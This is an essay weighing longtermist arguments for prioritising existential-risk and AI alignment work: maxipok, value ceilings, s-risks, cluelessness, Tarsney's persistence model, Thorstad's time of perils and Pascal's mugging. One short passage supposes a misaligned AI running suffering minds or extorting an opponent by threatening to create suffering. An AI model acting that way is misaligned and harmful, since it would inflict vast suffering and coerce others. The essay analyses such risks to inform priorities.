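Bostrom turned the priority of reducing existential risk into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that maxipok is a good guide only under a premise it calls Dichotomy. The premise is that likely futures cluster tightly around two levels of value, one very high and one near zero, and that nothing we do can move the future outside these clusters.

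The paper divides the benefit of an action *x*, compared with doing nothing useful, into two parts:

ΔEV = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

Here *P* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, and the subscript *b* marks the baseline. The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the future better if we avoid it. Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction by terrorists from 1% to 0%, but would lock in authoritarian rule that lowers the value of the future by 5%. With *K*_b set to 1, the first part is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice, even though it lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04.

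One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually reach a nearly ideal form. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Another defence is that value has a ceiling low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it. A hundred billion happy people on an unspoilt Earth sounds nearly perfect to many of us. But on this view humanity with one star might achieve close to 100% of the possible value, whereas it would achieve close to 0% if value grows with resources. Since Arbital leaves "value" undefined, two people could both accept the all-or-nothing premise and disagree about whether the same future is nearly ideal or nearly worthless.

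Limiting how good an outcome can be also creates a problem if there is no similar limit on how bad suffering can make it. About 10²² star systems are within reach, and the worst possible use of them would then be so much worse than the best is good that humanity's survival would be bad in expectation if the worst had more than a minuscule chance of happening.

The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than nearly any other likely use, which would make every other future comparatively worthless. The paper takes no position on this but points out that different groups could divide the stars among themselves. If those who use resources in the best way control 30% of them, the future has about 30% of its possible value, and a small change in their share changes the total slightly. This seems to be the paper's strongest argument, because it works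 even if Yudkowsky is right that most goals produce nothing of value. However, one reader pointed out that if vast numbers of groups divide the stars, their differences average out and the total becomes hard to influence, so preventing extinction before the division matters most again.

Another reader objected that maxipok is a heuristic, so it should be judged by whether it gives better advice than the alternatives, and a few counterexamples can't show that it doesn't. This reader proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, on which most events that could lock in a worse future would leave that future less than 10% as good as it could have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes. This is easier to believe than the claim that possible futures fall into two tight clusters, and it would still support ranking alignment near the top.

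Dropping Dichotomy raises the priority of the truck-driver paper only a little, since its effects would still have to last and not get lost among thousands of others. It raises the priority of work on who controls AGI much more. Arbital covered part of that work under "moral hazard", where an AGI's owners might declare themselves God-Emperor, and the weaker Dichotomy covers that case if they ruin nearly everything. It doesn't cover an even split of the stars between people who use them well and people who waste them, an exception the reader accepted. That split would lose half the endowment, and a rule of aiming only for an OK outcome might give no reason to prevent it.

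## Whether a vast possible future should decide what to do now

Ranking alignment above other work on the long-run future doesn't show that any such work should come before, say, giving children vitamin A this year. The size of the stakes settles that question only for someone who accepts four more premises: that value keeps growing as a civilisation gains resources, that the future will be good on balance, that people today can change it in a way that lasts, and that expected value is the right guide even when the payoff is enormous and the chance of getting it is small.

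### Does value keep growing with resources?

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) describes a choice between two options. One is a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", a society like ours without its worst flaws, confined to the solar system. The other is a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future across the reachable universe, with extinction otherwise. If value is proportional to resources and 10²² stars are in reach, the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times as good in expectation as a utopia around one star.

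Few people would take that gamble on humanity's behalf, which suggests that ordinary human values do not scale in the way the argument requires. Someone who wants love, good work and a thriving culture may want more of them up to a point, but probably not 10²² times more.

If value has a ceiling and common-sense utopia already reaches 80% of it, extinction would still lose that 80%, so preventing it would matter about as much as anything could. The rest of the universe would add at most another 20%, so Yudkowsky's 10⁵⁴ QALYs could no longer make up for a tiny probability of success.

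MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that it is hard to construct a plausible theory with such a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, it makes little difference in practice. The universe probably extends far beyond what we can observe and may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, so humanity changes the total value only slightly. Over such a small change, a curve that levels off is nearly a straight line, so the value of our future is again roughly proportional to our resources.

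The cap therefore has to apply to the difference humanity makes. A theory like this can rank one option above another even when the second is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value. Combining good with bad also causes problems. If the theory caps the two separately and treats them symmetrically, a single star system of misery among 10²² happy ones cancels more than half of the maximum value. If it subtracts bad from good before applying the cap, a universe in which millions of galaxies of happiness and misery exactly cancel out goes from worthless to mostly great when one happy solar system is added.

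These are serious problems for a theory that has to rank every possible universe. But a person who turns down the 0.001% gamble doesn't need such a theory, and having to accept the gamble is a major drawback of avoiding these problems.

Many people will be unsure which view is right, so MacAskill and Moorhouse try averaging three views, one without a ceiling and two with one. If every view scores extinction as 0 and the best feasible future as 1, common-sense utopia averages about 0.53, so the views with a ceiling have a lot of influence. Oddly, though, this scoring implies that the view without a ceiling should have fallen to less than a billionth of its earlier weight when astronomers began to realise, around the 1920s, that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Other ways of putting the views on a common scale increase that view's influence, and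 one gives it the highest stakes of the three. Uncertainty about the ceiling could therefore weaken the argument from astronomical stakes a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the scale.

### Is the future good in expectation?

Some people accept that the stakes are astronomical but set a different priority. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that preventing extinction makes space colonisation more likely, along with "the astronomical stakes that come with it". The group compares this to buying lottery tickets in which some of the prizes are terrible. It wants people to concentrate on "s-risks", risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. An event that created 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones would be an s-risk, although it would barely reduce humanity's potential.

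Misaligned AI is one possible source of suffering on a huge scale. An AI indifferent to suffering might run minds that suffer as workers, or simulate the history of Earth for research. An AI in conflict with a more compassionate opponent might extort concessions by threatening to create suffering. Each scenario is speculative, but any one of them would be enough to produce suffering on that scale.

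The group thinks expected happiness exceeds expected suffering, perhaps by a good margin, though not by the million to one that some prominent effective altruists have suggested. Whether that makes the future good in expectation depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. If the expected ratio is 20 to 1, someone who requires 100 to 1 should see the future as bad in expectation. The group also argues that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than achieving a great one, which is a small target. It therefore favours "worst-case AI safety", which tries to prevent the worst failures before trying to get everything right.

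In his draft estimates, MacAskill gives suffering about four to ten times the weight of happiness. At a weight of ten, the future is bad in expectation only if it holds more than a tenth as much suffering as happiness. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce, though he is far from certain about this. The disagreement is about how much weight suffering should get and rests on guesses about what future minds will be like, so better estimates of the number of stars would not help resolve it.

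*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) raises the possibility that we have no idea whether the distant future will be good. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political predictions declined toward chance about five years out, while the arguments for a good future need predictions that hold for millions of years. The paper argues that if we know nothing about the distant future, we should consider a good future and an equally bad one equally likely, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero.

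The paper applies this to an estimate of what $250 billion of biosecurity spending would achieve. The original estimate assumed that extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future years of life. Counting only people now alive reduces this to 4 × 10¹¹, or 50 years each for eight billion people. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, and the biosecurity spending would then do better than that on only one of the paper's six estimates of the risk.

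But the result depends on knowing almost nothing about whether the future will be good or bad. Raising the probability of a good future from 50% to 50.1% is enough to put biosecurity ahead on four of the six estimates, because even a tiny imbalance adds up to a very large number over 10¹⁶ years. An imbalance that small seems hard to deny when most people would rather create happiness than misery. Tetlock's evidence is also less bleak than it sounds. The philosopher Christian Tarsney notes in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) that the experts' accuracy declined toward chance but stayed significantly above it.

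The same sensitivity should worry anyone who relies on the 50.1% figure. At 49.9%, preventing extinction would look about as harmful as it looks beneficial at 50.1%, and nobody can estimate the goodness of the next million years to a tenth of a percentage point.

This problem affects alignment less than other work on extinction. *Axiological Cluelessness* quotes Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, who point out that a long-lasting civilisation may exist whether or not AI goes well. In that case, AI safety work aims to make that civilisation better, which is worth doing even if the civilisation would otherwise be worse than nothing. For someone who puts suffering first, it remains unclear which kind of safety work does this best.

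### Can a difference made now last?

Tarsney built a model to test whether our ignorance of the far future undermines longtermism, the view that what we should do now depends mainly on effects in the very long run. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Work to reduce existential risk would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now, in the hope that it then continues.

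The difference could be cancelled later in two ways. A new catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that people had saved, or another civilisation might have arisen in its place if it had died out. Tarsney writes *r* for the yearly rate of such events. The probability that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), which makes the expected value of the work on existential risk:

*EV* = *p* × ∫ (*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ × *n*(*t*)) × e^(−*rt*) d*t*

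Here *p* is the increase in the chance of surviving the first thousand years, *v*ₑ is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, *v*ₛ is the yearly value per settled star, and *n*(*t*) is the number of stars settled by time *t*. The integral runs from a thousand years from now until the last stars burn out. Settlers spread in a sphere at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time.

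Tarsney chose most of his inputs to be unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that if everyone on Earth spent a thousand years working only on humanity's survival, the chance of surviving that long would rise by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumes that each star would support 300 million people living good lives, far fewer than the 10²⁵ minds in Yudkowsky's estimate.

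| Yearly rate of cancelling events (*r*) | Value of work on existential risk, with public health as 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47 million |

The two options are equal at a rate of 0.000135 a year, or a little over 1% a century. In much of the range, making such events ten times rarer makes the work up to ten thousand times more valuable, because civilisation lasts longer and settles many more stars before one occurs. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, nearly all the value comes within the next one or two million years. Most of the cosmic endowment would still be out of reach by then, so the case for protecting the future can hold without counting the most distant galaxies.

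Settling other stars matters much more. If humanity never leaves the solar system, the rate has to be below about one event in 80 million years for work on existential risk to be the better choice. The threshold is this low partly because *p* is tiny. If *p* were 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system were a hundred times as valuable as it is today, a rate of up to 0.6% a year would be low enough.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky expected *r* to be low because a superintelligence would protect both itself and its goals. Good and bad outcomes would therefore both last. Tarsney's model requires both to last, since a bad outcome that soon corrected itself would not be worth much effort to prevent. The argument therefore depends more on goal preservation than on the number of stars, and the estimate of the endowment assumes that goals are preserved.

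### High risk and the time of perils

People who want more work on existential risk often say that the risk is very high. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this can undermine their own case. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century. The chance of surviving one century is 0.8, of surviving two is 0.64, and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of centuries still to come:

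(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*

Here *r* is the risk per century. The sum is close to 1/*r* when the risk is small, and at 20% it is four centuries. Removing all the risk from the present century would raise the expected total from four centuries to five, and halving that risk would add half a century. However low the constant risk is, protecting people for one century adds at most one century to the expected total, because the danger returns in the next.

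Even if the value of a century rises with the square of time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth only about 4.5 times the present century. The same proportional cut to a 0.2% risk is worth about 50,000 times the present century, because the lower risk makes a long future more likely.

The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" and that the risk will fall if it survives. Thorstad accepts that this would restore much of the value if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably not survive that period anyway.

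Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Greater international unity might make governments take existential risk more seriously, but he estimates that its importance to them would rise at most twentyfold. He calls Aschenbrenner's model one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But the danger in that model comes from consumption, whereas most of the risk that worries people comes from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.

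Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that matters most to Yudkowsky's argument, that AI itself ends the time of perils. A superintelligence that managed other dangers and kept its goals could bring later risk close to zero. Thorstad says only that the subject is too large for his paper. His calculation is a strong objection to anyone who expects the danger to continue at the same level, but it has little bearing on a single transition that either ruins the future or makes it safe.

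Reducing risk now can be very valuable even if such a transition is unlikely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that the calculation gives a small value only if one assigns almost no probability to risk ever falling close to zero. Suppose this century's risk is 20%, and there is a 1% chance that surviving it would bring later risk down to one in a million per century. Removing this century's risk would then be worth about 2,000 centuries in expectation, compared with one if risk were certain to stay at 20%. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years.

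This is a good answer to Thorstad, but nearly all of its value comes from a possibility that, in the example, has only a 1% chance of being true.

### Pascal's mugging

In 2007, Yudkowsky named a problem with this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging". A stranger threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless you hand over five dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a larger number. Unless the probability that the threat is real shrinks at least as fast as the number grows, a person who maximises expected value has to pay.

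Critics suspect that astronomical stakes work in the same way, with 10⁵⁴ QALYs making up for any improbability. But in a 2013 LessWrong post, Yudkowsky rejected all arguments about existential risk that multiply a tiny probability by a huge impact. He thought that several technologies, including AI, might plausibly decide humanity's future, so anyone pursuing a tiny chance of affecting it should be able to find a larger one. Arbital's rule against projects with a merely non-zero effect follows the same principle.

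His answer works for the danger itself. Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, far higher than the odds that the mugger is telling the truth. It works less well for one person's contribution. Tarsney cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could lower extinction risk by one percentage point, so each $1 million would have a one-in-ten-million chance of making the difference. That is small, but people vote in large elections at similar odds, and no one considers that a Pascal's mugging. Tarsney's own pessimistic estimate of that chance is five million times smaller.

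He proposes a rough test for how far a choice depends on remote possibilities, which is to ignore the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and see how large that probability must be to change the decision. On pessimistic assumptions, ignoring outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ might be enough to make public health the better choice, while optimistic assumptions might require ignoring 10⁻⁸ or more. His results also show how easily remote possibilities can dominate the comparison. If there is one chance in a thousand of settling other stars, and one in a thousand that the cancelling rate is at most one in a million a year, work on existential risk is worth at least 47 times as much as public health. Adding one chance in a million that each star supports 10²⁵ minds raises that to over 100 billion times.

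Ignoring small probabilities isn't a satisfactory alternative. If 100,000 donors each ignored a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing extinction, together they would pass up a one-percentage-point cut in the risk. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule that avoids this while also refusing the mugger. Tarsney has developed such a rule, and he finds that choices like the one in his model are borderline under it. A government deciding whether to fund a whole field can mostly avoid the problem, because its spending could change the odds by an amount nobody would ignore.

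### The case from people now alive

The practical importance of many of these objections depends on how strong the case for reducing extinction risk is without the far future. Extinction would deprive the eight billion people now alive of about 400 billion years of life, so lowering its probability by one percentage point saves four billion years in expectation. The best health charities save a year of life for $100, and at that rate four billion years would cost $400 billion. If Todd is right that $100 billion would be enough to lower the probability by one point, each year saved would cost $25.

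This case still holds if value has a ceiling, if we know nothing about the distant future, or if we doubt that the effects of our actions last for millions of years. None of these is a reason to care less about people dying in the next few decades. Under Thorstad's argument, removing one percentage point of a constant 20% risk still adds a twentieth of a century, which for a world of eight billion people is 40 billion years of life. Someone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities can also accept the case, as long as the risk from AI is substantial and the decision concerns a large programme of work.

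Doubts about whether the work will succeed are harder to escape. At Tarsney's pessimistic value of *p*, $1 million would give people now alive less than a hundredth of a year of extra life in total, compared with 10,000 QALYs if spent on public health. Eight billion people are too few to make up for such low odds in an expected-value calculation, though the population of a future spread across the stars can be large enough. Someone who bases the case on people now alive therefore needs evidence that AI will be dangerous soon and that alignment research makes it appreciably safer.

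The suffering-focused objection also applies when the case for alignment rests on saving people alive today. Someone who thinks the future is probably terrible can't set that concern aside just because saving the living is good, since their survival may bring that future about. Such a person has reason to support alignment only where it makes the worst futures less likely. And for anyone who counts only the living, time spent on safety means lives lost, as in Bostrom's 2026 models.
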